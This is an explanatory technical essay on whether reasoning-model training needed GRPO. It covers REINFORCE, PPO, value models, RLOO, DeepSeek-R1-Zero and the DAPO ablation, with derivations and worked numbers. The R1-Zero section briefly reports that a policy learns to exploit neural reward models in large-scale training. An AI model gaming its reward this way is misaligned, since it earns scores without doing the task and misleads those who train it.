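# Whether reasoning training needed GRPO and other new reinforcement learning algorithms

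## The question and the algorithms it concerns

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it gives an answer. Developers produce this behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credited it to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm". The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose training Guo, Yang and colleagues described in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

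DeepSeek used its own algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced in February 2024. GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, and PPO elaborates REINFORCE, a method Ronald Williams published in 1992. o1 appeared in September 2024 and R1 the following January. Their closeness to GRPO suggests that the new algorithm may have mattered, but reasoning models also came seven years after PPO and thirty-two years after REINFORCE. Other groups then proposed many modifications to GRPO, often claiming that training goes badly without them.

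If REINFORCE or PPO would have worked, the invention of an algorithm cannot explain why reasoning models arrived in 2024 and not in 2018 or 2021. The cause must be something else, such as better pretrained models, more computing power, more checkable problems, or the fact that few people had tried. If training collapses without some refinement from 2024, that refinement is enough to explain the timing.

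Some of the people closest to the work lean towards the first view. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after pretraining, names o1 and R1 as the first successes of RLVR. He calls its core idea almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and cites several sources for the view that such training became viable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards. Guo and colleagues, in their conclusion, attribute R1's reasoning to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute, and do not list GRPO. These remarks are limited evidence because they describe what worked, and a successful run doesn't show which of its parts were unnecessary. They do show that the algorithm's importance is an open question even among people with reason to promote it.

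### One training step

One example question in Lambert's book is "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The model being trained, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, samples several complete answers, say sixteen, each called a rollout. The rollouts differ because sampling is random. In some, the model adds the primes correctly, in some it leaves out 2, and in others it strays from the problem.

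The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a marked place, so a short program can then find the answer in each rollout and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the checker runs the submitted code against unit tests. The checker does not check the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches 77 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one with no mistakes.

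Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting it gives each right answer +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. These numbers, called advantages, measure how much better or worse each attempt did than expected. The update then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantages. The cycle then repeats with new questions and the slightly changed model.

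The training data includes no worked solutions. A rollout may run to tens of thousands of tokens, but it receives only a single number as a score. Most of the algorithmic work consists of finding a useful update to the model from so little information and keeping that update from being too large.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

Write $q$ for a question, $o$ for a sampled answer, $o_t$ for its $t$-th token and $o_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the model, $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ for the probability it gives the next token, and $r(q,o)$ for the reward. Training should maximize the expected reward

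$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\; o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(q,o) \,\right].$$

The difficulty is that $\theta$ affects this average only through which answers the model samples. A standard identity, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, gets around it and turns the gradient into an average over samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(q,o) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) \right].$$

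This is the policy gradient. Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the direction in weight space that makes that token more probable, and the reward scales it. The formula does not include the reward's derivative, so the checker can be any program. REINFORCE estimates this expectation from a batch of samples and takes a step along the estimate.

The estimate is unbiased but noisy. Suppose the model already solves a question nine times in ten. With rewards of 1 and 0, nearly every sampled answer pushes up its own probability, and the useful signal, that one answer in ten is wrong, has to emerge from many pushes that largely cancel. The remedy is a baseline $b$, an estimate of the expected reward, which the algorithm subtracts from the actual reward. With $b = 0.9$ the right answers get +0.1 and the rare wrong one gets −0.9. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient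 alone, provided $b$ does not depend on the answer it is applied to, because

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, b \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \right] = b \, \nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

REINFORCE has included a baseline from the start. Lambert recounts in his chapter on policy gradients that Williams spelled out REINFORCE as an acronym in which "Offset Reinforcement" is the reward minus a baseline, and wrote the update as $\Delta\theta = \alpha (r - b)\, e$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, $r$ the reward, $b$ the baseline, and $e$ the gradient of the log-probability. Williams left open where $b$ comes from, and the later algorithms differ most visibly in how they compute it. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to one question and uses the mean reward of the other answers as the baseline for each. PPO usually takes its baseline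 from a second neural network.

### The value model

That second network is the value model, or critic. It takes the question and a partial answer and predicts the final reward. $V_t$ denotes its prediction just before token $t$. The critic is trained alongside the policy to minimize the squared error between $V_t$ and the reward each rollout receives.

A good value model could do something that a single baseline per question cannot. Suppose a rollout is going well, $V_t$ stands at 0.6, and the next few tokens contain an algebra slip after which the prediction drops to 0.1. The drop of 0.5 locates the damage, and the algorithm can lower the probability of those tokens in particular and spare the sound work before them. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to turn predictions into advantages, formalizes this. With rewards counted at full value however late they come, which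 is the normal choice for language models,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of that token, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on actual rewards versus the value model's predictions. If correctness is the only reward, $r_t$ is zero until the answer ends.

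The value model is a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that has to be kept in memory and trained at the same time. Shao and colleagues add that it may be hard to train well, because it must be accurate at every token while usually only the last token of an answer receives a reward. Guo and colleagues think long reasoning makes this worse, because a model may revise or contradict its earlier steps, so a partial answer gives little indication of the final reward. This is a plausible reason to expect poor value models, but not a measurement of how poor they are.

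### PPO and the clipped objective

Sampling long answers is slow, so one would like to take several update steps on each batch of rollouts. After the first step, however, the rollouts come from a policy that no longer exists. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that repeated steps on the same data with the plain policy gradient often produced destructively large changes. Their fix starts from the importance ratio

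$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that did the sampling. A ratio of 1.5 means that the updated model is half again as likely to produce that token. PPO maximizes

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[ \min\left( \rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t \right) \right],$$

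where the expectation averages over the sampled tokens, "clip" holds the ratio within the stated range, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, 0.2 in the original recommendation.

For a token with a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that, clipping makes the token's gradient zero, so it no longer contributes to the update. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8. If earlier steps have moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient remains and can still correct the error. On the first step after sampling, every ratio equals 1, so no token is clipped and the PPO gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping therefore matters only to the extent that an implementation reuses its data.

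Schulman and colleagues compared training with and without the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without any limit averaged −0.39, pulled down by one task, a running "half-cheetah", on which it ended far below random. This clearly shows that some limit was essential on these tasks. But the policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, learning to move from scratch over a million time steps, and it would be rash to assume the same holds for a pretrained language model taking a few small steps per batch.

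### The KL penalty

The same paper also tried limiting policy changes with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the new policy moves away from the one that generated the latest samples. This method scored between 0.62 and 0.74 on the robotics tasks, lower than clipping at its best setting but much higher than training with no limit.

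When developers brought PPO to language models they kept the clipping and added a KL penalty with a different job. It ties the policy to a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, over the whole of training. The standard form subtracts from the reward at each token

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})},$$

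with $\beta$ setting the strength. Its purpose was to limit over-optimization. In training from human feedback the reward comes from another neural network, which is only an approximation of what people like, and a policy that strays far enough will find text that scores well and reads badly. A program that compares an answer with 77 leaves less room for this, and Lambert observes that many implementations for reasoning have turned the penalty off.

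### GRPO

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and drops the value model. For each question it samples a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives every token of answer $i$ the same advantage:

$$\hat{A}_{i} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The mean is the baseline, and the standard deviation rescales the result. In the example with four right answers out of sixteen, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers get about +1.73 per token and the wrong ones about −0.58. When all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing. The full objective of Shao and colleagues builds up from single tokens. Let $C_{i,t}$ be PPO's clipped term for the $t$-th token of answer $i$, that is, the minimum inside the PPO objective above, computed with that token's importance ratio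 and with $\hat{A}_i$ as the advantage. Each answer then gets a score $S_i$, an average over its tokens, and training maximizes the average score of the group:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|} \sum_{t} \left( C_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{i,t} \right), \qquad J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{S_1 + \cdots + S_G}{G} \right].$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $\beta$ again sets the strength of the KL penalty, and $D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at that token,

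$$D_{i,t} = x - \log x - 1, \qquad x = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})},$$

which is zero when the two models agree on the token and positive otherwise. (Guo and colleagues write the objective with one ratio per whole answer instead of one per token.)

GRPO also subtracts the KL penalty directly from the objective, whereas PPO for language models subtracts it from the reward, where it affects the advantages. Guo and colleagues suggest that in PPO the penalty adds up over an answer and may therefore discourage long ones, which would handicap a model that has to learn to think at length.

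Shao and colleagues presented GRPO mainly as a way to save memory, because it removes the critic that training would otherwise have to hold alongside the policy and the reference model. Their first use of it was modest by later standards. They took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions, scored its answers with a learned reward model, and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO was public from then on, but nothing in this result resembled a reasoning model.

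### The result to be explained: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained two models with GRPO, R1 and R1-Zero. R1's training had several stages, some of which used human-written or human-edited examples. R1-Zero's training used only reinforcement learning, which makes it the better test case.

Training started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Guo and colleagues skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate example solutions. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Simple rules computed the reward, which gave equal weight to answering correctly and following the format. The team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in their experience, a policy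 learns to exploit such models in large-scale training.

Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts. To save time, the system sampled 8,192 answers at once and split them into 16 batches, one per update, so by the last batch the policy was 15 updates ahead of the one that generated the answers. The importance ratio is meant to correct for this mismatch. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million sampled answers.

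Over that run, single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over several attempts reached 86.7%. The answers also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and began to include checking, backtracking and alternative approaches, none of which was rewarded directly.

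Two details of the run make it harder to credit GRPO for the result. First, accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when the team raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, a limit that is not part of the algorithm. Second, Guo and colleagues say that the base model's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages unintentionally included answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this exposure lets the model produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning can then pick out and strengthen. The base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems, so it produced many correct solutions to strengthen. If a model solved none of its training questions, every answer would earn the same reward, and neither GRPO nor REINFORCE could use those rewards to improve it.

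### Three meanings of "needed"

Disputes about whether reasoning training needed GRPO, or one of its successors, often run together claims that call for different evidence.

A refinement may be *needed to work*, meaning that training fails without it even when the base model, questions and compute stay the same. Accuracy either barely changes from its starting point or climbs and then collapses, and no sensible choice of the remaining settings prevents this. One successful run without the refinement refutes this claim for similar models and answer lengths, but a failed run supports it only weakly, because a badly chosen learning rate can make any algorithm fail.

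A new algorithm may be *needed for economy*. Training without it reaches the same accuracy but takes more memory, processor time or manual tuning, or loses more runs to crashes and restarts. Instability belongs here as long as a restart or a gentler setting fixes it. A claim of this kind is of little use without an estimate of how much more the training takes. A well-funded laboratory can afford to carry a value model through training, and doing so would not have delayed it for years. A hundredfold increase in expense might have, because a method that expensive is in practice little different from one that does not work.

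A new algorithm may also be *needed for the ceiling*, meaning that training without it makes steady progress but levels off at a lower accuracy, and more compute does not close the gap. This claim is the hardest to test. If a run with the algorithm reaches 50% after 500 steps and a run without it reaches 40%, the second run may be approaching a lower limit, or it may only be slower, in which case the algorithm just saves compute. Distinguishing the two cases requires training until the curves flatten, which takes a lot of compute, and most published comparisons stop well before that point.

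A missing refinement could explain why there were no reasoning models before 2024 only if training without it fails or costs enormously more. A refinement that only raises the accuracy at which training levels off could not explain it. If R1-Zero would have stopped at 65% on AIME without some refinement, any laboratory would want to adopt that refinement, but a team that lacked it would still have seen accuracy climb from 15.6% to 65% and known that it had found something.

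## How GRPO differs mathematically from REINFORCE and PPO

Much of the extra complexity in GRPO's objective, compared with the REINFORCE gradient, depends on whether training reuses its rollouts. If training updates the policy once per batch and then samples new answers, GRPO without its KL penalty is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline and each answer's term divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by the answer's length.

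### One update per batch

Write $\rho_{i,t}$ for the importance ratio of the $t$-th token of answer $i$. On the first update after sampling, every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect, so GRPO's clipped term $C_{i,t}$ is simply $\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i$. The ratio has the value 1, but it still varies with the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})} = \rho_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}).$$

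The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Setting $\beta = 0$ and writing $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the GRPO gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma\, |o_i|}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q) \right].$$

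Delete $\sigma$ and $|o_i|$ and this is REINFORCE with $\bar{r}$ as its baseline.

Shao and colleagues make the same simplification in an appendix, and it held exactly in their own experiment because they made only one update after each round of sampling. Clipping therefore cannot have contributed to the first published GRPO result.

Their run did include the KL penalty. Its gradient adds $\beta(x - 1)$ to each token's advantage, where $x$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. With their $\beta$ of 0.04, a token that the policy has made ten times rarer has 0.36 added to its advantage, and one that it has made twice as common has 0.02 subtracted. DeepSeek used a $\beta$ of 0.001 for R1-Zero, which makes both terms forty times smaller and the penalty very weak compared with advantages of around 1.

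R1-Zero does not quite meet the condition, because each round of sampling supplied sixteen updates and only the first had ratios of exactly 1. How far the other fifteen departed from REINFORCE depends on how far the policy had moved by then. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, *DeepSeek-R1* gives a clipping constant $\varepsilon$ of 10, which sets the limits on the ratio at −9 and 11. A ratio cannot be negative, so only the upper limit matters. If this limit applies to each token separately, it takes effect only once a token has become eleven times as likely, so there was almost no clipping. But the paper's objective has one ratio for the whole answer, the product of all its token ratios. If each of 5,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the product is about 148, so the limit might apply often. DeepSeek considered the setting important because too low a value cuts off the gradient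 for many tokens and hurts performance, and too high a value may make training unstable.

The whole-answer version also does not divide by length. With one update per batch, it reduces to REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline and division by $\sigma$.

### Eight answers, two of them right

Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a question and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, the same as with four right answers out of sixteen, so GRPO again gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

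RLOO compares each answer with the other seven:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

For a right answer, the other seven include one success, so its advantage is $1 - 1/7 = +0.857$. For a wrong answer they include two, which gives $0 - 2/7 = -0.286$. The other answers' rewards always sum to $G\bar{r} - r_i$, and substituting this into the formula gives

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar{r}).$$

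RLOO's advantage is therefore the mean-subtracted reward times 8/7, which gives $0.75 \times 8/7 = 0.857$. Leaving an answer out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Including it shrinks the expected gradient to seven eighths of its proper size without changing its direction, so raising the learning rate by one seventh compensates.

Dividing by $\sigma$ is a more serious departure. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) prove in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the gradient estimate is unbiased when the advantage is the reward minus a quantity independent of the answer. They list RLOO as meeting this condition, but not GRPO or PPO. In the example, GRPO's advantages are 2.02 times RLOO's for both right and wrong answers, so the two methods' gradients for this question point in the same direction. But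 the multiple differs from question to question, and changing the learning rate cannot cancel that difference.

The same analysis shows that the baseline that minimizes noise in the gradient is a weighted average of the rewards rather than a plain average. Each answer's reward is weighted by the squared size of that answer's gradient, because answers with larger gradients contribute more noise. If a quarter of the answers are right and their squared gradients are four times as large as those of the wrong answers, the best baseline is 0.57, compared with a mean reward of 0.25. Neither GRPO nor RLOO weights rewards this way.

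### Easy questions, hard questions and unanimous groups

With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation depends only on the share $p$ of right answers: $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It peaks at 0.5 when half the answers are right and falls towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Dividing by it therefore enlarges the updates from very hard and very easy questions.

| Right answers out of 8 | RLOO, right answer | RLOO, wrong answer | GRPO, right answer | GRPO, wrong answer |
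|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.14 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.86 | −0.29 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.29 | −0.86 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The sum of the absolute values of all eight answers' advantages roughly measures how much a question counts. Under RLOO, a question with four right answers counts 2.3 times as much as a question with one, compared with 1.5 times as much under GRPO. Both methods give the most weight to questions with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the difference is smaller under GRPO.

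For large groups, and ignoring length, GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is now the policy's chance of solving the question. REINFORCE follows the gradient of $p$, and GRPO divides that gradient by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Both objectives increase from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$, so a policy that solves every question is optimal under either. They differ when progress on one question competes with progress on another. Raising a question from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to GRPO's objective, while raising one from 50% to 55% adds 0.10, even though the two improvements raise average accuracy equally. The formula doesn't show whether this extra weight on hard questions helps, since questions that the policy already solves 95% of the time get the same extra weight as those it solves 5% of the time.

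If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, the group provides no training signal, because no answer did better than any other. RLOO gives every answer an advantage of zero. GRPO's formula gives 0/0, because the standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to make the advantage zero.

Unanimous groups are common on hard questions. A policy that solves a question 5% of the time fails all eight attempts with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. The probability falls to 44% with sixteen attempts, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and to 4% with the sixty-four used by Shao and colleagues. The computing time used to sample a unanimous group is wasted, but larger groups or a better choice of questions can reduce this waste.

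Dividing by length, by contrast, changes the balance between answers to the same question. In the example above, each token of a wrong answer gets a weight of $-0.58/1{,}000$ if the answer is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. Long wrong answers are therefore discouraged less per token, and short correct ones are encouraged more. The division also introduces a bias through the baseline. Normally, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 and the baseline's contribution cancels. Once each answer's term is multiplied by $1/|o_i|$, what remains is $b$ times the gradient of the average value of $1/|o|$. Subtracting this favours longer answers regardless of correctness. Several groups have proposed removing the length term, the standard deviation or both.

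### PPO and the setting of λ

With one update per batch, PPO too differs from REINFORCE only in how it computes the advantage. Suppose correctness is the only reward, $R$, and it arrives with the last token, $T$. Then $\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$ before the end and $\delta_T = R - V_T$. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel:

$$\hat{A}_t = (V_{t+1} - V_t) + (V_{t+2} - V_{t+1}) + \cdots + (R - V_T) = R - V_t.$$

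This is REINFORCE with the value model's prediction as the baseline. $V_t$ depends on the question and the tokens before $t$, but not on token $t$, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A poor value model therefore adds noise, which more rollouts can average out, but does not bias the gradient. If the value model predicted 0 everywhere, PPO would just be REINFORCE without a baseline.

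With $\lambda$ below 1 this guarantee disappears. If $K$ tokens remain after token $t$, collecting terms gives

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^K R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda^{k-1}\, V_{t+k} - V_t.$$

For a token $K$ places before the end, the actual reward has a direct weight of $\lambda^K$, and predictions make up the rest. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward's weight is about 0.006 at 100 places and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at 1,000. About 95% of the weight falls on predictions for the next 58 tokens. Early in a long answer, the advantage therefore mostly measures whether the value model's prediction rose or fell over the next sentence or two.

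The outcome still has an indirect influence, because training fits the value model to the rewards. If the predictions were perfect, the advantages would be right on average at any $\lambda$. If the value model predicts nearly the same value at every point, early tokens get an advantage near zero and the policy learns almost nothing from them. Systematic errors do more damage. If the prediction drops whenever the policy writes "wait, let me check that", training will discourage checking even in answers where checking led to the right result. More rollouts do not correct this, because the error recurs in all of them.

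Partial reasoning is especially hard to value. Suppose the policy drops a minus sign at token 2,000. If it usually checks its work and would find the mistake by token 6,000, its chance of success has barely changed. If it never checks, its final answer will probably be wrong. The correct prediction therefore depends on what the policy tends to do thousands of tokens later, which changes during training. This supports the objection in *DeepSeek-R1* that a partial answer is a poor guide to the reward because the model may revise it later.

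If half an answer gives little indication of the result, the best available prediction is close to the policy's average success rate on that question, which the group mean estimates without a value model. A value model therefore adds little, but with $\lambda = 1$ it need not do any harm. The case against PPO is much stronger at $\lambda = 0.95$, and PPO was highly sensitive to $\lambda$ in DeepSeek's own tests.

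### What dropping the value model saves, and what it gives up

According to *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), PPO keeps up to four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the value model and the reward model. Reasoning training with an automatic checker needs no reward model, which leaves three. GRPO and RLOO remove the value model, and switching off the KL penalty removes the reference model too. The value model takes more memory than the reference model because it is being trained, so the hardware must store a gradient and the optimizer's running averages for each weight, as well as the weights themselves. The reference model needs only its weights.

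A value model as large as the policy roughly doubles the memory and computation needed for the update phase. It adds nothing to sampling, which takes up much of the time when answers are long, so total processor time should less than double. That is still a lot of extra hardware for a model with 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek could have used a value model and dropped it to save resources. The training software that *DeepSeek-R1* describes supports PPO, can load a value model when the algorithm needs one, and moves each model out of the processors' memory once its phase is over.

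The group mean is also a reasonable estimate of a question's success rate. With eight answers per question, RLOO estimates the success rate for each answer from the other seven. If the size of an answer's gradient is unrelated to its reward, the error in this estimate makes the variance about one seventh higher than it would be if the success rate were known exactly. But each question needs several answers, so with 16 answers per question, a batch of 512 rollouts covers 32 questions rather than 512.

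GRPO's group mean is the same for every token in an answer, so it can't separate the tokens that decided the result from the rest. Suppose the first 100 tokens of a 5,000-token answer settle the result, because the policy has either found the right substitution or missed it. An ideal value model would have $V_t = R$ from then on, so the remaining 4,900 tokens would get advantages of zero and contribute no noise. GRPO gives all 5,000 tokens the same advantage and relies on many rollouts to average out the noise from the irrelevant ones. An accurate value model for long reasoning would therefore be useful if someone could train one.

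### Do pretrained models need less variance reduction?

PPO's techniques come from research on agents that start with random weights. Such an agent spreads its probability over many actions, its gradient estimates are very noisy, and one bad update can ruin it, so it makes sense to accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this is a bad tradeoff for a language model that has already gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Although the vocabulary is huge, the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradients are less noisy to begin with.

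A small calculation helps explain why a confident policy generates less noise per token. It uses the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. The expected squared size of this gradient is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. This is almost exactly 1 for a model that chooses evenly among tens of thousands of tokens, and about 0.02 for a model that gives one token 99%. The calculation covers only the last layer of the network.

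Ahmadian and colleagues tested the idea on models with about 7 billion parameters, trained for summarization and helpful dialogue against learned reward models. They ran PPO with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward rose steadily with $\lambda$, so $\lambda = 1$, the setting with the most noise and the least bias, did best. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it, then the importance ratio as well, left performance the same or slightly better. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, REINFORCE with a running-average baseline beat the reference summaries 70.7% of the time, against 67.6% for PPO. The gap was wider on dialogue with Llama-7B, at 55.3% against 32.0%. But the PPO model's dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, about a third as long as REINFORCE's, which suggests that something went wrong in that PPO run and that a better-tuned one would have come closer.

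These experiments used a context of 512 tokens, while reasoning can run to thousands. The extra length strengthens the case against a low $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward still has a direct weight of 0.08 fifty tokens before the end, but the loss of signal is far more severe over thousands of tokens. Longer answers also weaken the claim that noise is not a practical concern, because each token adds to the expected squared size of the answer's gradient. At the same level of confidence per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens has two hundred times the expected squared gradient of an answer of 50, and one reward multiplies all of it. Pretraining makes each token less noisy, but the formulas alone do not show whether this outweighs the effect of having more tokens.

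### Where the algebra stops

The comparisons so far cover only expected gradients, or rough estimates of their variance, at a single point in training. Two methods with the same expected gradient would agree given unlimited samples, but an actual run has a few thousand updates with a few hundred rollouts in each. Halving the typical error of a gradient estimate takes four times as many rollouts, so a method with ten times the typical error needs a hundred times as many to learn equally well. An unbiased method could therefore be too noisy to use in practice, and even though GRPO reduces to REINFORCE, one of the remaining differences between them could still matter a great deal.

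Differences in performance may also come from how the algorithms are run rather than from their formulas. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web, and found that RLOO learned from markedly fewer samples than GRPO. They attribute the advantage to their RLOO always training on samples from the current policy while their GRPO reused older ones, rather than to GRPO's standard deviation or length term. GRPO can be run just as easily with a single update per batch, which would avoid this reuse. They did three runs per setting, and another language model judged the answers, so the finding may not hold for mathematics with an exact checker.

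When training uses each batch for only one update, REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO and PPO with $\lambda = 1$ all multiply the same log-probability gradients by a centred reward. They differ only in what they subtract from the reward and how they scale the result. If GRPO explains why reasoning training worked in 2024, the cause must lie in those differences or in what happens when training reuses its samples.

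## What the later modifications change and what their authors measured

In early 2025 a team led by ByteDance used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model, and reached 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% after training the same base model with its R1-Zero recipe. The team's paper, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), attributed the gap to weaknesses in plain GRPO: the policy stopped exploring, the rewards were noisy and training was unstable. The team noted that other groups had met similar trouble and suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. With a few changes to GRPO, which they named decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization (DAPO), they reached 50%.

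### DAPO's ablation

In each round of training, the team sampled 16 answers to each of 512 questions and made 16 updates from them, the same number of updates per round as R1-Zero. They limited answers to 20,480 tokens and used about 17,000 mathematics questions, rewritten where necessary so that every answer was an integer. The base model started near 0%. They then added the changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

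| Training setup | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + asymmetric clipping | 38 | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | +8 |
| DeepSeek's own run on the same base model | 47 | |

Nine of the twenty points come from the two changes to how training handles overlong answers, those that hit the length limit. Another eight come from dynamic sampling, which determines which questions go into a batch. The two changes to the policy gradient objective, asymmetric clipping and the token-level loss, together add three points.

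The smaller steps are hard to tell from noise. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The team averaged 32 attempts at each question, 960 answers in total, which leaves a standard error of up to 1.6 points on each score and up to 2.3 on the difference between two scores. These errors cover only the randomness in sampling answers from a finished model. Two training runs with identical settings can also produce models with different scores, and the table gives one number per row. *DAPO* warns that minor changes in data or settings can grow during training into large differences in outcome.

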